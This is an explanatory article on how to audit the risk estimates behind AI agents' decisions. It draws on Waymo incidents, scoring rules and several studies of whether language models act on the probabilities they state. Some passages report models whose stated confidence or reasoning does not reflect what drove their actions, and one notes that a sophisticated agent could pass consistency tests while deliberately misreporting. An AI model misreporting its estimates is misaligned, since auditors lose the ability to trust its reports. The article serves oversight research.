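# Auditing the probability estimates behind an AI agent's high-stakes decisions

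## What an audit of a risk estimate has to establish

AI agents now make decisions that can injure someone if they are wrong, such as whether a driverless car should brake or a medical agent should call a doctor. Each decision relies on a risk estimate, which is the probability that the agent assigns, or acts as if it assigns, to a harmful event when it chooses. Auditing the estimate means determining afterward whether that probability was a sound basis for the decision.

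The outcome of a single decision is weak evidence of whether the agent estimated the risk correctly. An agent that wrongly ignores a danger with a 1 in 500 chance of occurring will see no harm from it 499 times out of 500, while one that rightly ignores a one-in-a-million danger will, very occasionally, still hurt somebody. Reviewers who know how an incident ended also tend to judge the decision by that outcome.

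A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how much a verdict on an agent's response can differ from a verdict on its risk estimate. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. The facts come from a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one, and was alongside a queue of five cars stopped in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. She reported minor injuries.

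Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) defends how the taxi braked after the girl came into view. The taxi detected her as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human driver, according to the company's model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, is investigating whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). That question concerns the seconds before anyone stepped out, when the taxi's speed of 17 mph reflected some estimate, explicit or not, of how likely a child was to appear. Waymo's evidence about the braking doesn't establish whether that speed was appropriate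 for the street.

An auditor has to establish which estimate drove the action, whether that estimate was reasonable given what the agent could know at the time, and whether the action fit the estimate and the stakes. The first has to be checked because a system may compute several probabilities, report one and act on another.

An audit can find that a risk estimate was sound but the action taken on it was not. In late April 2026, another empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) relates the company's account that the car detected the water, identified that it might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The estimate seems sound and the action inconsistent with it, but an outsider can't confirm this without the number. "Might" covers a wide range of probabilities, so the software may have underestimated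 the danger, or estimated it correctly and driven on anyway.

*Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) draws a similar distinction between whether forecasts are consistent with observations and how useful they are to whoever uses them. Derr and Williamson credit this distinction to Murphy and Epstein's work in the 1960s. They treat consistency with observations as a precondition of usefulness, but it doesn't guarantee usefulness, as the arithmetic of a single decision shows.

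### A robotaxi beside a queue of stopped cars

Take a simplified version of the Santa Monica situation. A robotaxi passes a queue of stopped cars, and its software puts the probability that a pedestrian steps into its path in the next two seconds at p = 0.0005, or one in two thousand. Slowing down costs C, which covers the passenger's lost seconds and the nuisance to traffic behind. A collision costs L. Suppose that slowing always prevents the collision, and that a robotaxi which keeps its speed hits any pedestrian who steps out. Slowing then costs C whatever happens, while keeping speed costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Slowing is the better choice when

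pL > C, that is, when p > C/L.

The action threshold is C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss from a harm that acting would have prevented. When the probability of that harm is above the threshold, acting has the better expected result. If a collision is a thousand times as bad as slowing, the threshold is 0.001. The robotaxi's estimate is below that, so it does not slow.

An auditor later suspects that the true value was 0.002, four times the robotaxi's estimate. On the robotaxi's estimate, keeping speed had an expected loss of 0.0005 × 1000C = 0.5C, half the loss from slowing, so keeping speed was the better action. On the auditor's figure, the expected loss was 2C, twice the loss from slowing, so the robotaxi should have slowed.

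A fourfold error leads to the wrong action only if the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The robotaxi would still have been right to keep going if the software had estimated 0.0001 and the truth was 0.0004, and right to slow if the estimate was 0.005 and the truth was 0.02. The threshold is itself open to dispute. Someone who thinks a collision is ten thousand times as bad as slowing would set it at 0.0001, and by that standard the robotaxi should have slowed on its own estimate of 0.0005. The fault would then lie in the action, or in how the software weighs a collision against slowing, even if that estimate was exactly right.

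Someone watching from the street wouldn't see any of this. On average, nobody steps out in 998 of every 1,000 such passes if the auditor is right, or in 999.5 if the robotaxi's figure is right.

An audit also has to establish which event p refers to. In this example, p is the probability that a pedestrian steps out, and slowing affects only whether a collision follows. Had the robotaxi slowed, a pedestrian could have stepped out and walked on unhurt, and a record of collisions would not include the event. An auditor who counts only collisions is therefore measuring the estimate and the driving together. To separate them, the auditor needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if the agent, or a substitute for it, had acted differently in the same situation. The example makes this easy by assuming that slowing prevents all harm, but in Santa Monica the taxi braked hard and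 still made contact.

### Calibration and scoring rules

The usual way to test probability estimates is to collect many of them and check whether they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Tail calibration, a stricter requirement for extreme outcomes, also covers how severe those outcomes are when they occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single estimate, and a calibrated forecaster may still know little. In *On Individual Risk*, Philip Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated there, and so is one with a crystal ball who announces 0% or 100% and is right every time.

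Scoring rules pick up that difference. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and a proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief. Write x for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. In the form that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use, where lower is better, the Brier score is

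(x − y)²

and the log score is

−y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x).

For the robotaxi's estimate of 0.0005, the Brier score is 0.0005² = 0.00000025 if nobody steps out and 0.9995² ≈ 0.999 if somebody does. The log score is −ln 0.9995 ≈ 0.0005 if nobody steps out and −ln 0.0005 ≈ 7.6 if somebody does. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that rain has a 30% chance and reports 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 20% instead gives 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.22, which is worse because lower scores are better.

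The Brier score and the log score diverge for probabilities near zero, where estimates of rare dangers sit. The Brier score can't exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' comparison of four sets of solar-flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency's set came third on the Brier score, ahead of Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but last on the log score, with an infinite average. Some researchers find such a severe penalty unacceptable, but it may be appropriate for software that rounds small risks down to zero.

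Under the elementary scoring rule, which is also proper, a forecast's score depends only on which side of a fixed threshold θ it falls and whether the event occurs. The penalty is 2θ for a false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for a missed event, a ratio of θ/(1 − θ). In the robotaxi example, a false alarm wastes C, and a missed event loses L − C more than slowing would have. Setting C/(L − C) equal to θ/(1 − θ) gives θ = C/L, which is the action threshold. With θ at 0.001, estimates of 0.0005 and 0.0009 always earn the same score, and estimates of 0.0005 and 0.002 never do. Because the rule scores only the decision an estimate would have led to, it is a poor test of whether the estimate itself was good.

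### Whether a single event has a true probability

The auditor in the example suspects that "the true value" was 0.002, but it is not at all obvious that such a value exists. Estimating a probability from data requires a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable to the current one, and any event belongs to many such classes. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) pointed out that the probability can change with the class chosen. He argued that this problem, which philosophers had mostly attributed to definitions of probability as frequency, also affects the other main accounts of probability whenever they are specific enough to guide a decision.

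The choice of class can decide whether the robotaxi's estimate passes the audit. Suppose that pedestrians step out in 0.0005 of all passes beside stopped queues, and that a tenth of these passes happen outside schools at drop-off time, where the frequency is 0.002 (about 0.00033 elsewhere). Software that outputs 0.0005 on every pass is perfectly calibrated across all passes, but outside schools at drop-off time its estimate is a quarter of the actual frequency, so the robotaxi keeps its speed where it should slow down.

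The natural reply is to use the narrowest class available, but narrow classes run out of data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a version of an old puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. A thousand people attended and ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts present paid, and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian, the only such person there. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 judged as an attendee, 0.1 judged as a scout and 0.33 judged as a Canadian, and the class of Canadian scouts contains nobody else to learn from. (As it happens, the counts clear him. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where there were only ten, so one person must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Combining information can settle what picking a class cannot, though real data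 are seldom so obliging.)

Dawid finds the same difficulty with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. As one adds facts about Sam, fewer people match him, until only Sam is left. Dawid sees no clear reason why the death rate among those who match should settle at some "deep" risk along the way, and little evidence that it does. With enough physical detail, even a coin toss might become predictable, and its probability would go to 0 or 1. Likewise, 0.002 would look far too low to somebody sitting in the stopped car and watching a child open the door.

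Dawid instead starts with the individual probabilities and tests them against outcomes in every subset of cases that the forecaster's own information can pick out. Two forecasters who have the same information and pass all of these tests must agree in the long run. A forecaster with better information will give different numbers that average out to the cruder ones, as 0.002 and 0.00033 do to 0.0005, so a risk depends on what the forecaster knows. The result also holds only in the limit. The forecasts would still pass if the numbers for any finite group of people were changed, so there is no definitive value for Sam. Dawid's view is that objective individual risks do not exist.

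*Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* takes the other side, arguing that every probability becomes a single-case probability when somebody uses it. A patient who must accept or refuse a treatment decides once. Even someone who appeals to long runs has to treat a one-in-a-million chance as safe to ignore on this occasion. That seems right about decisions, and the robotaxi did have only one pass to decide about. But the paper also holds that probability is epistemic, a matter of what someone knows, so it doesn't support the idea that the pass had a true probability, independent of anyone's knowledge, for an auditor to find.

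Treating the estimate as a degree of belief doesn't solve the reference class problem either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain the belief. An auditor faces the same difficulty, though it eases when there are many cases. Roth and Tolbert show that if two models disagree about a large share of the cases, the disputed cases form a reference class, and their outcomes will count against at least one of the models. With only a single case, an auditor may have no basis for choosing between two well-supported estimates.

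An audit can therefore judge an estimate by whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. The "true value" of 0.002 is shorthand for the probability that this information supports. Available information includes what the agent could have used but did not, since otherwise using less information could excuse a bad estimate. It excludes anything that came to light only afterwards. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA lists the drop-off hour, the crossing guard, the other children and the double-parked cars. These count as available if the taxi's maps, clock and sensors could have supplied them. The girl's path across the road does not count. Whether her getting out of the car counts is harder to decide. She used the right rear door, on the side away from the taxi, and the reasonable estimate would change considerably depending on whether the sensors could have detected her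 there.

Somebody has to decide which information a risk estimate should use, and an auditor who decides this after seeing the crash can reach either verdict by choosing what to include. Dawid suggests that, for courts assessing the risk of violence, a statute could specify which characteristics to take into account. The resulting estimates would be cruder than a full study of the individual, but one could test them. For a robotaxi, the equivalent would be a list of inputs fixed before anyone calculates the risk.

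## Finding out which estimate the agent acted on

This part of an audit can be fairly easy for a driving system. If the system's planner, which chooses speed and path, bases its choices on an explicit probability, engineers can log that probability at every step. The auditor of the robotaxi beside the stopped queue can then read 0.0005 from the log, but still has to check that nothing rounded, capped or overrode that number before the planner used it. A system that runs as one neural network from camera to steering may not contain such a number.

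An agent built on a large language model may not contain an explicit probability estimate either. Its decision to call a doctor is a few words of output text, and no variable in the program need represent the probability that the patient is getting worse. An auditor who wants that probability can ask the agent for it (an elicited belief), look for it in the network's internal activity, or infer it from the agent's choices (a revealed belief). Elicited and revealed beliefs can differ.

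### Asking, probing and inferring from choices

Asking the agent for its estimate takes little effort and works on any model, even one whose owner doesn't give access to its internals. But the model may produce its answer through a process that has little to do with how it made the decision. Training that rewards certain ways of talking about uncertainty could also change the stated estimates without changing the decisions.

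A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes on three open models while the models played games with hidden information. Each probe predicted something the model could not see, such as an opponent's card, from the activations just before the model chose its move. In four of five settings, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question. Predictors of the same type, trained on the raw game information, stayed near chance on the quantities that required more than counting past moves, so the probes were not simply doing the inference themselves.

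A probe's drawback for an audit is that it can recover information the agent's decision didn't depend on. Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes to predict the true answer, so each one recovers the most accurate information that a simple readout can find in the activations. When they pushed the activations towards a particular belief, the models' moves changed only weakly. Playing the best move for the decoded belief would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. A probe is therefore better evidence of what information the agent had than of which estimate it acted on. That evidence still helps an auditor judge whether the estimate was reasonable. If a probe could recover a child's position from a taxi's activations, the taxi had that information available, even if it didn't use it to set its speed.

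Choices are the most direct evidence of what drove an action, but a single choice reveals very little. In the robotaxi example, where the action threshold is 0.001, an auditor who knows how the software weighs a collision against slowing can conclude from the car keeping its speed only that the estimate was below 0.001. Without knowing that weighting, the auditor can't conclude even this much. A robotaxi with an estimate of 0.002 would also keep its speed if its software treated a collision as 400 times as bad as slowing, because the threshold would then be 0.0025. To narrow the range, the auditor has to put the same situation to the agent repeatedly with different stakes and find where the choice changes. If the agent acts when the threshold is 0.3 and declines when it is 0.4, its revealed belief is between 0.3 and 0.4.

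How the agent weighs outcomes is then a second unknown. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a method that combines a model's elicited beliefs with an estimate of its utility function (the value it acts as if it places on each combination of action and outcome). The method then attributes losses either to wrong beliefs or to misaligned preferences. This works only if the model bases its choices on the elicited beliefs, which needs a separate test.

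### Testing a stated probability against decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues published such a test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026). They gave language models descriptions of patients. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, so that stating a number could not influence the decision, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The researchers knew the true diagnosis but did not give it to the models.

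The sufficiency test checks whether a model's decisions reflect information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If the model acted on the 30%, the choice of which patients to diagnose was random, and the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 45% of the diagnosed patients and 15% of the others have the disease, the decisions drew on information missing from the stated probability. An auditor who judged the 30% would then be judging the wrong estimate, even though it is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill.

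The monotonicity test checks that decisions move with the stated probability. For an agent that holds probability p, the expected value of action a is

p·u(a,1) + (1 − p)·u(a,0) = u(a,0) + p·d(a), where d(a) = u(a,1) − u(a,0).

Here u(a,1) is the value of the action if the patient has the condition, and u(a,0) is its value if not. As p rises, actions with a larger d(a) become more valuable relative to the others, so the average d(a) of the actions the agent picks should never fall. With only two actions, the agent should diagnose the condition more often as its stated probability rises. With deferral as a third option, it is less obvious whether the agent should choose each action more or less often, so the general requirement on the average d(a) is needed.

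The auditor can run both tests without knowing the utility function u. The sufficiency test works because the patient's details enter the formula only through p. Once p is fixed, they cannot affect the choice under any utility function, and any remaining variation is noise. For monotonicity, Yamin and colleagues sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and search over all possible values of d(a). If no set of values makes the average rise or stay level from group to group, no utility function can reconcile the decisions with the reports. They also prove that, without access to the model's internals, reports and decisions can establish nothing beyond these two conditions. If both hold, some near-rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have produced the same data.

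The mathematics assumes that an action's utility depends only on the action and the true state. Without this assumption, a utility function could explain any behaviour. But the assumption also means that a preference can look like a belief in the sufficiency test. For example, a robotaxi might slow more readily near schools because its software gives more weight to a child's injury. If its estimate also understated the danger there, the robotaxi could fail the test despite reporting that estimate honestly.

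Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. The size of the failure varied a lot. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability cut the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. DeepSeek's margin of uncertainty included zero. Nine of the 16 combinations strictly passed the monotonicity test, six were consistent with a weaker version in which decisions sometimes fail to shift, and Llama violated the condition on the fever task.

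So the stated probabilities were incomplete but, for the stronger models, close to whatever the decisions reflected. Even passing both tests would not have proved that a model believed the probabilities it reported. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting, and that a model can pass with probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

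### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder went further in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), asking whether a single hidden number could account for a model's many different answers about the same case. (Wilder also worked on Yamin and colleagues' paper.) They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to identify werewolves from transcripts of the party game Werewolf, predict which condition of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average, and decide whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease.

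Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was, and one of those asked for an exact probability. The other 13 asked for decisions, and 12 of those came in matched versions. For example, "Act if the probability is at least 10%", "a missed case is nine times as costly as a false alarm" and a bet that wins nine points or loses one all set the threshold for acting at 10%. An agent that has a belief about how likely the event is and some grasp of expected value should make the same decision in each version.

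Smolin and Wilder then fitted a model in which every answer about a case depends on one latent belief z, between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies randomly around z, and for each decision prompt

logit Pr(act) = α + β·logit(z),

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), and α and β are constants fitted to that prompt, with β positive. The agent is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, so the fitted constants reveal the threshold that the language model behaves as if it applies. To test the fit, the researchers inferred z for new cases from the likelihood questions alone and predicted the decisions, and then did the reverse.

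For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Weak models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case did not detectably improve the predictions, which suggests that something like a single degree of belief underlies the strong models' answers. The most useful result for an auditor is that the simplest method, asking one question for a probability, achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined when used with the best models.

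GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder plotted, had fitted thresholds closest to those in the instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction about costs. Their decisions in both settings still varied with the same underlying belief, but they did not consistently convert it into a probability and compare that with the threshold. If such a model states 20%, the figure may rank the case correctly against others but still be the wrong probability for an auditor to compare with C/L.

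### Confidence that does not change the action

A more discouraging result came from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. Their test, RiskEval, which they released in January 2026, lets a model answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining scores 0. A model with confidence c in its answer expects c − λ(1 − c) points from giving it, so answering is worthwhile only if

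c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% at a penalty of 1, 91% at 10, and 99% at 100. The prompt stated the penalty but not the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on three sets of questions, with penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence didn't change as the penalty rose, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 and above, far below the 91% or more needed to justify answering. Its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

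The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence and the known penalty to decide whether it should answer. GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties, divided by 1 + λ, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and every other model's score rose too. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the confidence figures contained useful information that the models failed to use. That reading is generous for these questions, because a model that always abstained would have scored 0, which is better than any of the ten models scored even with the rule imposed. Most of them were badly overconfident. The experiment does show that the models' stated confidence did not govern their decisions to answer.

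It is harder to tell what governed the agent's decision. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) ran into this problem with three small open models playing card, dice and board games. After each move, they asked the model in a separate call for its belief about the opponent's hidden state, without showing it the move. Where the moves responded to the state of the game at all, they suited the stated belief more often than chance for two of the models, by 19 and 17 percentage points, and slightly less often than chance for the third. Kingston and colleagues note that such a mismatch could mean either that the agent ignores its belief or that it follows a different belief it never stated. Their two prompts also described the opponent differently, which could account for some of the disagreement.

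### Reasoning traces as a record of the estimate

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and an auditor might hope to find the estimate the model acted on there. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied one such model, gpt-oss-20b, in a small text-based maze where it had to fetch a key and open a door. The study used probes to estimate the model's belief about its situation, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position.

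They use these two ingredients to split the expected loss from each move into two parts. The belief–action gap is the value lost by not choosing the best action for the belief the agent held. The value of perfect information is what the agent could still have gained by knowing its situation exactly. If the robotaxi had itself estimated a probability of 0.002 and kept its speed anyway, at an expected loss of 2C instead of C, the belief–action gap would be C. With perfect knowledge it would slow only for the 0.2% of passes in which someone steps out, at an average cost of 0.002C, so perfect information would be worth a further 0.998C. An auditor would attribute the gap to the agent's decision-making and look for the cause of the remaining loss in its sensors and predictions.

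In the maze, the gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, because the model's belief about its position, as read by the probes, was vaguer after reasoning. Reasoning appears to have made the moves fit the belief better without making the belief more precise. These figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%.

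Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a move, to see when the model's preference settled. The median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text identifiably stated the choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or fragments of words). Much of the text after the settling point may therefore describe or justify a choice the model would already have made. Changes of preference also didn't usually follow from corrected facts. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move coincided with a change in whether the model's reports about its surroundings were correct. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

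The text does influence the action, however. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's preferred move tended to follow the transplanted text. Inserting one sentence stating that the second-choice move was correct always reversed weak preferences and reversed very strong ones 62.5% of the time. Editing the activations in a direction associated with a given move worked no better than editing them in a random direction, even though a probe could decode from the same activations how decided the model was. This adds to the doubt that what a probe can decode is what the agent used.

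Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers that shared the same reasoning also predicted each other better than answers that did not. If someone restarts a model after an accident with the same inputs but no record of its original reasoning, it may arrive at a different estimate from the one it acted on.

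### Why the studies disagree

The best models Smolin and Wilder tested behaved as if they held a belief and acted on it, while the models in RiskEval hardly reacted to the stakes. Model strength explains part of the difference. All ten RiskEval models date from 2025, and several are the small or cheap versions in their families. Kingston and colleagues used models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The weaker models Smolin and Wilder tested also did badly.

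The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder asked about facts outside the model, such as a patient's kidneys, and offered two ordinary courses of action. In RiskEval, the question is about the model's own answer, and the cautious option is refusing to answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that training discourages such refusals. An agent trained to complete tasks might similarly tend to carry on, which is often the choice that an audit of an emergency has to assess. RiskEval also requires the model to derive its threshold from the penalty, whereas four of Smolin and Wilder's 13 decision prompts state the threshold. This difference probably matters most for weak models, since the strongest ones did nearly as well when they had to work out the threshold from costs or odds.

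Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested some of these explanations more directly. They built problems in which the correct probability follows from the data in the prompt and the penalty for each error is explicit. This let them separate losses caused by wrong stated probabilities from losses caused by decisions that didn't fit the stated probabilities. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort made no errors of either kind. With reasoning switched off, it lost a good deal through decisions that didn't fit its probabilities. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time. On harder problems, the models that had been perfect lost points mostly because their probabilities were wrong. The gap between a model's stated probabilities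 and its decisions evidently varies with the reasoning setting, so an auditor who measures it at one setting cannot assume it is the same at another.

Training can also weaken the link between an agent's stated probabilities and its actions. When Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, only on the quality of its decisions, its decisions improved considerably but its stated probabilities barely improved. They suggest that the model may have learned to go from evidence to action without using any belief it could report. If so, an agent trained this way may not have acted on any estimate that an auditor could recover, and the probability it gives when asked would explain little about what it did.

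It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, then later decided whether to pass each answer on to a user or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence derived from the probabilities the network assigned to the possible answers showed no such difference.

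A model that abstains whenever its confidence drops below some level would produce the same pattern, even if its confidence were an honest estimate of being right. To check this, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with the answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention in the four models that answered without reasoning first, but predicted correctness no better than chance. In one model, Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with a score of 0.94, against 0.66 for correctness.

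An auditor can take some reassurance from the connection between an agent's stated confidence and what it will do. But if both come from a general readiness to go ahead, their agreement does not show that the agent weighed a probability of harm and found it acceptable. Kumaran's models abstained in 4% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, so they were able to hold back. But RiskEval found that raising the penalty for an error did not make models hold back more. A model's confidence can therefore track its actions closely even when the stakes have almost no effect on either.

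### Using a stated estimate in an audit

The probability an agent states is evidence about the estimate it acted on, and this evidence is stronger for more capable models. An auditor can find out how strong it is by running the sufficiency and monotonicity tests on a batch of similar cases, with the same model, reasoning effort and prompts as the agent used. If the agent fails the tests badly, the auditor can't judge its decision by assessing the probability it stated.

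A number that the agent logged before acting is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. The number comes from the same run and the same reasoning as the action, and the action could have depended on it. A later explanation comes from a new run, which may reason differently and may already include the outcome. None of these studies compared the two kinds of record directly, but Smolin and Wilder's result on shared reasoning suggests that the logged number is better evidence. Sun and colleagues' work also supports this, because they found that Qwen3-8B made better decisions when it first stated its probability in the same conversation, although the probabilities were no more accurate. Requiring an estimate in advance can apparently make the agent use it. It can also change the agent under audit, since training on decisions alone produced much smaller gains when the model had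 to state a probability first. Logging a number doesn't guarantee that the agent acted on it, because the models in RiskEval gave answers that contradicted the confidence they stated in the same response.

All of this evidence comes from events far more common than those in an emergency audit. In Smolin and Wilder's test cases, the event was true 18% to 48% of the time, and the lowest threshold they set was 5%, fifty times the robotaxi's 0.1%. They also treat any stated probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. Repeating Yamin and colleagues' tests on a danger of 1 in 500 would take far more cases, since a sample of 200 would have only about a one-in-three chance of containing even one harmful event. RiskEval comes closest to the right range. At its highest penalty, a model should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below about 1%. On the harder questions, the mismatch between stated confidence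 and action grew as the penalty rose.

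## Checks that need no outcome

Once an auditor knows which estimate an agent acted on, they can check whether it is consistent with the agent's other estimates and compare it with what people or other models estimate from the same information. Neither check requires knowing how the emergency ended, so both can start the day after it. This also avoids hindsight bias, as long as nobody tells those people or models what happened.

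### Probabilities that contradict each other

A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance has made a mistake, whether or not it rains. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures such mistakes by imagining a trader who bets against the forecaster. The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices in a market, one price per question. A trader who moves a price from F to p gains ln(p/F) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee whatever happens, which is zero if the prices are consistent and positive if they aren't.

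In the rain example, the trader's best move is to lower rain to 55% and no rain to 45%. If it rains, the trader loses 0.086 on the first question and gains 0.096 on the second. If it stays dry, the trader gains 0.117 and loses 0.107. The profit is about 0.01 either way. In general, when p and q are two probabilities for the same event (here 60%, and the 50% implied by the forecast of no rain), the guaranteed profit is

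V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

Paleka and colleagues treat a V of 0.01 or more as a failed check. They ran ten kinds of check on language models from 2024, using questions taken from prediction markets and generated from news articles. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite.

Models with larger violations also tended to have worse Brier scores. Across all ten checks, the correlation between the two was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The check with the strongest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, compared the probability of P, the probability of Q given P, and the probability of both. Checking that an event is no more likely than something it implies gave weaker correlations, 0.51 and 0.21. On the news questions, larger violations of the check on opposites went with better Brier scores, with a correlation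 of −0.36. Part of the pattern arises because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

These correlations compare whole forecasters, so an auditor can use them to judge which of two agents is probably better, but not whether a particular estimate is right. Making a forecaster more consistent also doesn't reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove the trader's profit, its forecasts became more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate.

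The conditional check is also the easiest to adapt to an emergency. Suppose the robotaxi's software gives a 1% probability that a door opens in the stopped queue, a 20% probability that somebody steps into the lane if a door opens, and a 0.05% probability that both happen. The first two numbers multiply to 0.2%, which is four times the third, so the auditor knows that at least one of the three is wrong, but not which.

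### Why rare events need a ratio scale

The arbitrage metric would miss that fault. For 0.002 against 0.0005, V is about 0.0005, a twentieth of the level that counts as a failure. The metric would also miss the fault if an agent gave 0.0005 to "a child steps out" and 0.0003 to "anyone steps out". The second probability can't properly be lower than the first, because a child is someone. The first is 1.67 times the second, but they differ by only 0.0002, and V is about 0.000025. At ordinary probabilities, such as 50% and 30%, the same ratio gives a V of 0.043, well above the failure level.

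For small probabilities, V is close to (√p − √q)², so if the ratio of p to q stays fixed, V shrinks in proportion to them. If both are below about 1%, V can't reach the 0.01 cutoff, even when one of them is zero. V is more sensitive near zero than a plain difference (the same gap of 0.0002 gives a V roughly 600 times smaller around 50%), but it still isn't sensitive enough for dangers with a probability of one in two thousand.

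A check on rare events should therefore compare ratios or differences in log-odds, which are nearly equivalent for such small probabilities. The action threshold can help set the tolerance. The robotaxi's estimate of 0.0005 is half its threshold of 0.001, so a twofold inconsistency is enough to change what the car should do.

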